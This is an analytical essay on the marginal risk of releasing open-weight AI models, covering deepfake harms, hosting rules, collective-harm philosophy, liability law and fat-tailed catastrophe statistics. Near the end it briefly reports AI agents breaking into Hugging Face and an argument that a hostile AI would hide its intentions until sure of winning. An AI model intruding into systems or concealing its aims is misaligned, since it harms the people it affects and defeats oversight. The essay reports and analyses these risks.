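Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative path in four stages. A small disturbance occurs, and its effects spread through connected systems such as markets and governments. These then amplify one another, and eventually a system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights reinforce one another, though none would destroy civilisation on its own.

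The argument depends on the third stage, because harms that only add up need not cause a collapse. In an invented example, if each of 100 incidents does one unit of damage, the total is 100. If each incident also makes the next one 2% worse, the total is 312. But after the first ten incidents, the totals are 10 and about 11. Analysts could hardly tell the two cases apart from early data, even if they could measure the damage precisely.

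The evidence so far mostly shows harms adding up rather than compounding. Harms compound when earlier incidents make each new one more damaging. For example, if juries became less willing to believe genuine recordings as fakes became more common, later crimes would be harder to prosecute. A rising number of images is not evidence of compounding, since more offenders or better software would produce the same rise. The deepfake defence and the reuse of old abuse images to create new ones make compounding plausible, but both are links between particular harms, and neither has been shown to weaken the courts or any other institution in a lasting way.

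Societies also repair damage. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path shows partial recoveries interrupting a general decline. The decline continues if new damage arrives faster than institutions recover, and she leaves the location of the critical thresholds to other work. Her thought experiment describes how a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate its likelihood. Much of it concerns government surveillance and automation, which would not depend on open weights. The harms in this section fit mainly into her categories of manipulation and insecurity. At present they justify monitoring for signs of compounding, but not adding an estimate of human extinction risk to the assessment of an image model.

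### Small benefits, hosting rules and criminal law

The benefits of open models are also often small, numerous and uncounted. Besides data privacy, Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who need models without safety filters to simulate how people behave, including when they write abusive messages. They argue that open models also spread decisions about acceptable AI behaviour more widely and make markets less concentrated. They don't estimate the size of these benefits. An analyst who adds up the small harms but ignores the small benefits will get a biased answer. To take an invented example, if an open image model saved a million people $20 of work each per year, the benefit would be $20 million a year, and probably nobody would record it.

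Still, a larger total benefit doesn't justify every harm. Most of the people who save time are not the women and children in the pictures, who did not agree to be harmed for others' benefit. The benefits also come mainly from other uses of the models. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, about 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants depicted identifiable people. A site could remove these variants and keep the rest.

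Civitai's record suggests that hosting rules can work. The site prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no variants designed to make them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material and was removing five to ten a month. Its rules on adults were weaker. At the end of 2024 they prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but did not explicitly prohibit models that could make them, and tens of thousands of Celebrity variants remained available. Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. The hand-checked sample contained 197 deepfake variants from Hugging Face and 1,884 from Civitai. The rules explain only part of this gap, because the sites attract different users and Hugging Face seems to have acted mainly on complaints.

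Banning the most active uploaders could remove much of the supply of Celebrity variants, at least until they opened new accounts. Half of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded these variants had posted only one each. The other half had posted about 96% of the total, and a single account had posted 975.

Criminal law can apply to people who are beyond a website's control. The UK has made it illegal to adapt a model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries a sentence of up to five years, according to Free Press Journal. People can still use the same base model for anything lawful. But the law applies only in the UK, and IWF notes that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every EU country. Police also have to find the offenders, who can work unobserved on their own computers.

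Hosting rules and criminal law probably burden legitimate users less than limits on release do, but they may not burden society less overall once policing, moderation and the harm that continues despite both are counted. Limits on release would come too late for Stable Diffusion and Flux, because people already have copies. Developers of future models can also reduce the danger before release by removing abuse images from the training data, which Casper and colleagues describe as a widely recognised safety measure. This leaves most uses of the model intact, though an offender can still fine-tune it on the images the developer removed.

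## Is a developer responsible for a small share of a harm that others also enable?

A developer can be partly responsible for a harm even if withholding its model would not have prevented it. Philosophers disagree about why, and courts in some countries have made exceptions to the usual rule that a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct. Whether a release should go ahead is a separate question that depends largely on what the decision would change. One company's decision may change very little, while a government that sets rules for all companies may change a great deal.

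### Two different excuses

A developer may say that the harm would have happened anyway, or that its contribution is too small to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals steal $100 million a year with the help of existing models. If they would steal the same amount after a new release, the first claim is true. If they would steal $100.1 million, the first claim is false, and the developer has to argue that the extra $100,000 is negligible.

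Philosophers discuss both excuses as problems of collective harm. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes the "inefficacy argument" that if a single act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from that act.

### "It would have happened anyway"

The best-known reply is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Parfit imagines that two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Harms like this, with more than one sufficient cause, are called overdetermined. Neither shooter made a difference, so if an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, neither did anything wrong. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm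 someone. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which in this case is both shooters.

Suppose two companies independently publish equally dangerous open-weight models, and an attacker who uses one would otherwise have used the other. Neither company alone made a difference, but by Parfit's rule both belong to the group that together caused the harm.

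The answer changes if the second company published only because the first had done so. The first company could then have prevented the harm alone, so it is the only member of the group responsible. Parfit describes a similar case, in which one person poisons a victim and another, knowing that the victim is about to die painfully, saves a third person's life in a way that kills the victim painlessly. He blames only the poisoner. On the most favourable reading, the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards after a rival does apply to companies in the second company's position. A company that would have kept its safeguards if its rival had done the same has a better excuse than one that planned to drop them anyway.

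Parfit's rule works less well when a harm needs several contributors but not all of them. If any three of five releases would be enough to cause it, any three of the five developers could together have prevented it, so there is no single smallest group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, raises a more basic objection by asking why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful group. She adds that Parfit later admitted that his membership rules left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

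Parfit (1988), in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, went further and wrote that the mistake had been his own. He no longer thought that anyone needed to appeal to what people together do. Most people will still think that both shooters acted wrongly, but this can be explained by the fact that each meant to kill and neither could be sure that the other would hit. A developer that has carefully established that its model duplicates an existing one is in a different position.

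### "My addition is too small to matter"

Parfit's reply to this excuse doesn't depend on groups. He accepts that people can usually ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but argues that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million. Nor should the engineer ignore it if many components in many reactors each carry that chance every day, because one would soon fail. The same reasoning applies to a model release that slightly raises the chance of a very large harm, or to a long series of such releases.

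Sometimes most contributions really do make no difference. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken. More generally, if one unknown act out of n triggers a total harm B, the expected harm of each act is:

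(1/n) × B = B/n

Kagan concludes that a person should not act if this is greater than the expected benefit.

Suppose 20 open image models will appear over several years, and one of them will push the number of fake pictures beyond what the police can check, causing harm equivalent to $200 million. If nobody knows which release will do this, each has an expected harm of $10 million. Afterwards, 19 of the 20 developers could truthfully say that their model made no difference, but none could have known this in advance.

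The calculation gives every release an equal chance of being the trigger, which may be wrong. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes Mark Budolfson's argument that shoppers might learn about slack in the supply chain and become confident that they are far from the threshold. Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) rejects the expected-harm answer as Kagan and others have given it. A developer usually knows more than a shopper, since it can count the comparable models and ask the police about their backlog. The next release may have far less than a 1 in 20 chance of overwhelming the police if they have plenty of spare capacity, and a far higher chance if they are almost overwhelmed already.

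Nefsky's best-known objection to Kagan is that some harms may have no trigger. It relies on another of Parfit's cases, in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings but is in agony by the end. Vance (2025) says there is no fact of the matter about when the victim's pain increases. If so, no torturer has a chance of being the one who increased it, and there is no probability to multiply by the size of the harm.

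Kagan holds that even a case like this contains a threshold. Gunnemyr says in *Making a vague difference* (2024) that Nefsky found serious weaknesses in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was false. Another blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), argues that philosophers misdescribe such cases. It says that either many turns of the dial each make the pain slightly worse or a few make it much worse, and that the expected harm is about the same either way.

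This dispute matters less for open-weight models than it might seem, because harms such as the theft of someone's savings or a deliberately started epidemic either happen or don't. A release that makes such events slightly more likely adds expected harm even if nobody can identify the victims. Nefsky's objection is stronger for diffuse harms, such as declining public trust in genuine recordings, where there may be no particular release that made things worse.

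### The laboratory and the three developers

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks both excuses. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger very probably wrote it, since his LessWrong profile links to The Real AI, the newsletter it comes from.

Krueger imagines a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He says its conduct obviously does not become acceptable when it learns that another laboratory is equally careless. He allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's lives at risk.

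The example is convincing, but the laboratory would also fail a correct marginal assessment. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. If a second has the same independent risk, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 21.4%, so the second adds ten percentage points. The analogy therefore shows that a rival's recklessness does not necessarily make one's own contribution small, but it is little help in assessing a model that duplicates an existing one.

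He also calls marginal reasoning anti-cooperative. Developers ought to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a norm that lets each of them point to the others makes agreement harder. He says this is a criticism of the norm, not of individual developers.

His argument from the number of developers is weaker. He wrote that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so "naively" the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Such a reduction would hardly make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. But dividing a total by the number of contributors does not show what each contributor changes, and Parfit and Kagan both reject this method. In Parfit's example, five people rescue a hundred miners when four would have been enough. Under an equal division, each rescuer gets credit for 20 lives, even though the fifth added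 nothing and could have saved ten other people elsewhere.

In one commenter's counterexample, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system built decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 86.4%. With three, the figures are 99.2% and 89.28%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk.

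The same assumptions show how much the risk would fall if some of the three stopped.

| Developers that stop | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.28% | |
| One | 86.4% | 2.88 points |
| Two | 72% | 17.28 points |
| All three | 0% | 89.28 points |

If any one of the three developers stopped alone, the risk would fall by 2.88 points. The three reductions add up to 8.64 points, so about 80 points of the risk would not appear in any developer's marginal assessment. The assessments miss this risk because it is overdetermined and each developer treats the other two as given.

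Krueger accepted that his analysis had been too naive. He added in a footnote that the simple division overstates marginal risk because several developers may each be able to cause the same catastrophe, and because they use similar technology and so may all fail for the same reason. But he noted that more developers also means more competition, which may encourage them to take greater risks.

He also pointed out that the division is more accurate for small risks. If each of three developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 points to a total of 2.97%, almost exactly a third. He argued that a developer facing a risk as large as the commenter's would have a selfish reason not to start. The problem would then resemble a stag hunt, a game in which people want to cooperate as long as they trust the others to do so. The commenter agreed that a marginal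 calculation ignores the possibility of coordination.

### How courts treat several contributors

In most negligence cases, a claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Applied strictly, this test would clear both of Parfit's shooters. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could argue that its precautions would have made no difference. They write that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

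Courts relaxed the test in two well-known cases for a slightly different reason: the claimants could not prove who had caused the harm. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), workers with mesothelioma had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and medical evidence could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk. In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

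Neither ruling transfers easily to open-weight models. A developer whose model was a true duplicate could argue that it had not increased the risk, so the reasoning in Fairchild might not apply. Manufacturers made DES to the same formula, whereas models differ, and a developer's share of downloads may be a poor measure of its share of misuse. In both cases, the defendants had sold the harmful substance or exposed their workers to it. With AI misuse, a criminal usually inflicts the harm, which can break the legal chain of causation between the developer and the victim.

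Williams and colleagues think that the risk of liability is real in principle, for example if several models contribute to a sexual deepfake of one person, but they do not offer a full legal analysis. They add that a company may be in a worse position if it recognises a danger, introduces safeguards and then weakens them to match a competitor, because it could hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

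Meta's critical threshold in February 2025 used a stricter version of the but-for test. To reach the threshold, a model had to be "uniquely enabling", which Meta defined as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". None of the five asbestos companies would meet that definition, and neither would any developer in the commenter's example.

### Acting on the difference a decision makes

The best defence of marginal reasoning is that a decision can only be judged by what it changes. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers someone who knows that everybody else will cause a collective harm whatever he does. Trying to "cooperate" would be pointless, and the fault lies with the others. Parfit makes a similar point about a cart that carries water to thirsty men. A person who arrives when the cart is full has no moral reason to add another pint, because the water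 would only overflow. Withholding a model that truly duplicates a public one may be equally futile.

On this view, blame is a separate question. Nefsky discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's example of two friends at a picnic, one of whom spreads the blanket over a gardener's flowers while the other is fetching drinks. Kutz thinks the second friend owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, despite having done nothing wrong. Similarly, a developer might owe help to the victims of misuse even if withholding its model would have protected nobody. The comparison is imperfect because the friends share a project and competing developers do not. Market-share liability also separates the questions, since it determines who pays for a past harm without showing what any one company could have prevented.

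The defence assumes that the others will go ahead regardless. *When is inefficacy objectionable* treats a moral theory as having a real problem if everyone follows it correctly and together they still cause a disaster. The three developers are in this position if each continues because stopping would remove only 2.88 points.

The difference a decision makes also includes its influence on other developers. If one developer's decision to stop created a 10% chance that both of the others would stop too, it would reduce the risk by an average of 11.5 points, four times the original figure. A company that ignores this influence underestimates its marginal effect, though it may have no good way to estimate the influence. The influence could also be close to zero, or negative if rivals rushed to take the company's customers.

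A government with authority over two of the three developers can remove 17.28 points, and an agreement that binds all three can remove all 89.28. Under marginal reasoning, a regulator therefore has a much stronger case for acting than any one company does. But no government can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so "it would have happened anyway" may be true of the harms those models make possible, whether a regulator or a company is deciding.

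## How should rare but catastrophic outcomes be counted?

A rare catastrophe should count as its size multiplied by its probability, even if nearly all past attacks did little harm. But assessors of an AI model know neither the size nor the probability of the worst attacks. A few extreme events account for much of the recorded harm from terrorism and epidemics, but researchers disagree about how much worse future events could be than past ones. No known AI-enabled attack has caused mass casualties, so estimates of the worst misuse rest mainly on judgement.

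### The Pareto distribution

Human height has a thin tail, meaning that most adults are close to the average and none is ten times as tall as another. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) imagine that American heights instead followed a power law with about the same average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, about 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

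The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If every event has at least size m, the probability that an event exceeds size x is:

P(X > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rarer. If a is 1.38, doubling the size divides the probability by about 2.6, whether from 10 deaths to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The formula also gives the median, the mean and the share of all harm that comes from the worst fraction p of events:

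- median = m × 2^(1/a)
- mean = m × a / (a − 1), if a is above 1
- share of harm = p^(1 − 1/a), if a is above 1

| Exponent a | Median, as a multiple of the minimum | Mean, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.38 | 1.65 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 6 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value | not defined |

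The median barely changes from row to row, while the mean rises faster and faster as a approaches 1. When a is 1 or less, the mean has no finite value. The average of the observed events then never settles, no matter how many an analyst collects, because an event large enough to raise it sharply eventually occurs.

### What a mostly harmless record leaves open

Scott Alexander notes in his blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. He concludes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, though he accepts that mass killing is possible. The median is fair evidence about the typical attacker, but it puts no limit on the mean, since it would still be zero if four attacks in ten were catastrophic.

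A short record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the chance of one is small. If each attempt has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, the probability of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. For the 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents that Righetti cites, that probability is above 5% for any q up to about 21%. Hardly anyone would put the chance of catastrophe that high, but they would be relying on what they know about biology and the attackers rather than on the count of 13.

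A model can raise expected harm by leading to more attacks or by making the worst attacks worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attacks a year each kill at least ten people, and that deaths per attack follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a = 1.38. Expected deaths are then about 3,600 a year. If a model leads to ten more similar attacks a year, it adds about 360 expected deaths. If it instead lowers a to 1.2 and the number of attacks stays the same, it adds about 2,400, although the median death toll rises only from 17 to 18.

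An analyst would notice the extra attacks long before the change in the tail. The standard error of an estimate of a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events, so detecting a fall from 1.38 to 1.2 with 80% power takes about 400 attacks, or four years of data in this example. At the 2.6 biological attempts a year that Righetti estimates, collecting that many would take about 150 years, even if every attempt led to an attack.

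### Terrorist attacks

The value of 1.38 comes from Clauset and colleagues. They used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and June 2006, of which 9,101 were fatal. The average fatal attack killed 4.35 people, and the worst, at the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. They fitted a power law by maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the recorded death tolls most probable. The power law fitted the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. Their exponent is 2.38 because it describes the frequency of attacks of a given size. The exponent for the chance of exceeding that size is one lower, or 1.38.

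The curve fit the data well in a statistical test, and the researchers rejected one alternative, the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They argue that the largest attacks follow the same pattern as smaller ones and are not outliers. In support of this, the fitted curve gives about a one-in-four chance that at least one of 547 attacks would be as deadly as the one on the World Trade Center. By contrast, when they adapted an existing model of where terrorism occurs to predict deaths, it never predicted ten or more in a single attack.

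If small and large attacks follow the same pattern, analysts can learn about the rare, large ones from the common, small ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this to seismology, where small and large earthquakes follow one power law.

But the exponent depends on which attacks are included. Clauset and colleagues counted deaths and injuries together and found an exponent of 1.51 for attacks outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 1.02 for attacks inside it. The mean is then 3 times the minimum outside the OECD and 51 times the minimum inside it. The estimate for OECD countries has a standard error of 0.09, so the true value could easily be below 1, where the mean is infinite. The exponent for deaths also rose from about 1 to about 1.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks.

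The fit for chemical and biological weapons gives an exponent of 0.5, which would imply an infinite mean. But it uses only 19 attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. This is too little data to estimate a tail for the weapons that matter most to the debate about open-weight models.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed roughly 1,000 or more people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS) account for 82% of the deaths.

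They fitted a power-law tail to the 25 or so epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, and their estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62. Taken literally, this gives an infinite mean, which is impossible because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. So they transformed the death tolls to make the world population of 7.7 billion correspond to infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. This gave a finite "shadow mean" of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the data. When smaller epidemics are included, the shadow mean is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the data.

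The upper bound largely determines the mean when the exponent a is below 1. In an invented example with a minimum of 1,000 deaths and an exponent of 0.62, the mean is 240,000 deaths if no epidemic can kill more than 150 million people, and 1.1 million if the bound is 7.7 billion. The median is about 3,100 in both cases. Nobody has seen an epidemic near the higher bound, so we can't tell from data whether the curve continues that far.

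The small sample also leaves the exponent uncertain. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from about 0.4 to 1.7, and the mean is finite if the exponent is above 1. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could point to a finite mean. To test the effect of errors in the historical record, they varied each death toll by up to 20% and, separately, removed up to seven epidemics. The estimated exponent stayed below 1 in both tests. Neither test addresses the possibility that a power law is the wrong shape.

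Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, examined that possibility with the same 72 epidemics. He found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits them well. The power law adequately described only the 21 largest, which each had more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also rose as he raised the cut-off, whereas a true power law would give a stable value. Corral then generated 72 artificial epidemics from the log-normal distribution and found the same patterns that had suggested an infinite mean.

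His criticism casts doubt on the infinite mean, but not on the importance of the tail. The log-normal distribution he fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths, five times the average in the data. More than half of that mean comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than there are in the world. Capping deaths at 7.7 billion reduces the mean to about 14 million, which is still twice the figure that Cirillo and Taleb obtained from a power law. Two curves that both fit the record can therefore give very different expected harms, and the one with the finite mean isn't necessarily more reassuring.

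Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that death tolls can follow a power law even if growth rates have a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak of m cases grows at rate r for a time T before anyone controls it, so its final size is m × e^(rT). If growth rates vary between outbreaks so that the chance of a rate above z is e^(−bz), the chance of a final size above x is:

P(X > x) = P(r > ln(x/m) / T) = (m / x)^(b/T)

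This is a Pareto distribution with exponent b/T. If the response takes 15% longer, the exponent falls from 1.38 to 1.2 and the average outbreak becomes 65% larger. A modest delay or a slightly faster pathogen could therefore make the tail considerably heavier.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked whether cost-benefit analysis still works when a tail is fat and its thickness is uncertain. He put the chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C at about 5% and of more than 20°C at about 1%, but called these figures crude and "wildly uncertain". He argued that the uncertainty itself makes the problem more serious.

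He set consumption today at 1 and called consumption about two centuries from now C. The poorer the future is, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to it. Weitzman set this value at C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a society that has lost 90% of its consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as people do today. Writing y for the logarithm of C, the amount people should give up now for one guaranteed unit in the future is:

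E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here β is a discount for time and f(y) is the probability density of y. A disaster is a very negative y, which makes e^(−ηy) enormous. If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the answer is still finite, because the curve falls faster than e^(−ηy) grows.

The argument depends on the fact that nobody knows the spread. An analyst estimating it from a limited number of observations must average over bell curves of many possible widths, which produces a Student t-distribution with a fatter tail. An outcome five standard deviations below the average has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under a bell curve, but about 1 in 3,700 under a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Further out, the probability falls only as a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but the integral remains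 infinite for any finite number of them.

Weitzman kept E[M] finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to λ, a measure of how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The dismal theorem states that, for any fixed amount of data and prior knowledge, E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

If η is 2, a λ of 100 puts minimum consumption at about 1% of today's level, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. In the worst case, an extra unit of consumption is then worth 10,000 or one million times what it is worth today. A one-in-a-million chance of that case adds 0.01 to E[M] with the higher minimum and 1 with the lower. Without discounting for time, E[M] is 1 if the future is exactly like today, so an analyst could roughly double it by raising λ from 100 to 1,000, although nobody knows how to measure λ.

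Weitzman gave the same answer to critics who would remove the infinity by imposing a bound. The result would be finite, but it would depend on a bound that "we really do not understand". The only solution he accepted was strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

### Nordhaus's reply

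William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he had worked through in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he agreed that extreme events need careful analysis but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

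One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰.

The tail must also be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, which η measures. In a simplified version of his argument, the chance that consumption falls below a small level c is proportional to cᵃ, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if η is at least a.

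To measure how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of 4.2 for falls of more than about 15%. Taking 3 as a representative exponent, he concluded that the result would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

The correct threshold is probably 3, because he seems to have applied a condition for the density to an exponent for cumulative probability. This matters for the worst cases, falls of more than 70%, where his estimate was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. Weitzman's η of 2 is less than one standard error below that. Past economic disasters therefore neither support an infinite result nor firmly rule it out.

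Nordhaus also points out in his draft that the dismal theorem contains no policy choice. If the worst asteroids dominate the expected harm but no policy could stop them, they should not affect the choice of policy.

He distinguishes "strong tail dominance", in which the answer keeps changing however far into the tail the analyst looks, from a weaker kind, in which the tail matters a great deal but the answer eventually settles. Climate change can be an example of the weaker kind. Quiggin (2017) excluded unlimited losses and outcomes with a probability of 1% or less, and still found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the upper tail of possible warming. So rare outcomes can dominate a decision even when every quantity is finite.

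### A fat tail or an unknown tail?

A fat tail can be a feature of the outcomes themselves or a result of the analyst's uncertainty about them. An analyst can calculate with a fat tail whose shape is known. If the tail exponent a were known to be 1.38, the mean would be 3.6 times the minimum, even though nobody could predict the size of the next event. In Weitzman's theorem, the outcomes themselves may be thin-tailed, and the fat tail comes from uncertainty about how widely they vary.

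Uncertainty about a usually raises expected harm, because lowering a increases the mean more than raising it by the same amount reduces it. If a is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.56, the mean is 4.4 times the minimum, compared with 3.6 if a is known to be the midpoint, 1.38. The effect is larger if a might be below 1. Suppose no event can exceed a million times the minimum, and an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a is 1.38 and a 10% chance that it is 0.9. The mean is then about 6.3 times the minimum, and nearly half of it comes from the 10% case.

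The distinction between ignorance and a known fat tail affects what people should do about the risk. More evidence reduces ignorance, and in this example it would probably lower the estimate, since the analyst expects to find that a is 1.38. More evidence would not change a known fat tail, so only fewer attacks or better defences would reduce the harm. The main problem with estimates of AI misuse is ignorance, but the tail may also really be fat, because a deliberately released virus could spread like a natural one.

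### Do these results apply to AI misuse?

The terrorism data are a poor guide to epidemics, because most of the attacks involved guns or explosives, whose harm does not spread from person to person. Clauset and colleagues fitted a curve to the tail of the data, which contains about 14 attacks a year. Extended far beyond the data, the curve gives an annual chance of about 0.13% that an attack kills more than 10,000 people. This happens to be close to the 0.16% that Righetti's inputs give for a lone attacker starting an epidemic of that size. But the curve implies an average of 36,000 deaths in such an attack, or about 50 expected deaths a year, while Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 4,000 a year, about 80 times as many.

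Natural epidemics are a better guide to how far a known virus might spread, although medicine and population have changed since the Black Death. The table uses Righetti's probabilities and changes only the assumed number of deaths per epidemic.

| Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year now | With AI coaching | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76,000 (historical median) | 120 | 870 | 750 |
| 2.5 million (Righetti's assumption) | 4,000 | 28,000 | 24,000 |
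| 7 million (Cirillo and Taleb's adjusted mean) | 11,000 | 80,000 | 69,000 |

Using the mean instead of the median changes the estimated marginal risk about ninetyfold, even when the assumptions about what AI can do stay the same. The mean is the right figure for expected harm, but the historical mean depends heavily on a few epidemics, most of which occurred before modern medicine. An analyst should therefore present it as a rough guide.

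Neither record includes attackers with AI help, who might choose a worse pathogen or spread it more effectively. In the simple growth model above, slower defence relative to attack also means a larger T and a fatter tail. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic viruses, while defence would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a worry for pre-release testing to examine, not as an established fact. Models that sped up vaccine development could make the tail thinner. Whether smaller attacks would reveal such a change in time is a separate question.

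Weitzman's infinite result does not apply to an assessment that counts deaths, because the world population limits the total and each death counts equally. In his model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as people become poorer. An analyst could restore the problem by treating human extinction as far worse than eight billion deaths, but would then face the wider difficulty of reasoning about extreme stakes. Weitzman's point about ignorance, however, applies more strongly to AI misuse than to climate change, because he could draw on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, while nobody has comparable studies of how much a model changes the size of an attack.

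Nordhaus's point about policy matters most for marginal risk. A fat tail makes total expected harm large, but the marginal risk of a release is only the change it makes to that total. If total expected deaths are 4,000 a year and a new open-weight model leads to 1% more attacks of the same kind, it adds 40 expected deaths a year, however fat the tail is. A critic who claims much more than that needs evidence that the model also makes attacks more likely to succeed or makes the largest attacks larger. A developer who claims that the release adds almost nothing needs evidence on the same points.

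## Would smaller disasters give warning first?

Smaller disasters would probably come first if AI made attacks much more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts stayed as rare as they are now, a catastrophe could easily come before any smaller disaster. To be useful, a warning also has to arrive before developers publish the weights of the truly dangerous model, because no government can recall them afterwards.

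### The case for waiting

In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* for relying on warnings from smaller disasters. A month earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed an open letter supporting open weights.

He thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. His examples are 9/11, COVID-19 and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigners should push for pre-emptive limits only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks AI takeover qualifies because a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He excludes hacking because he expects governments to step in after billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet collapsed.

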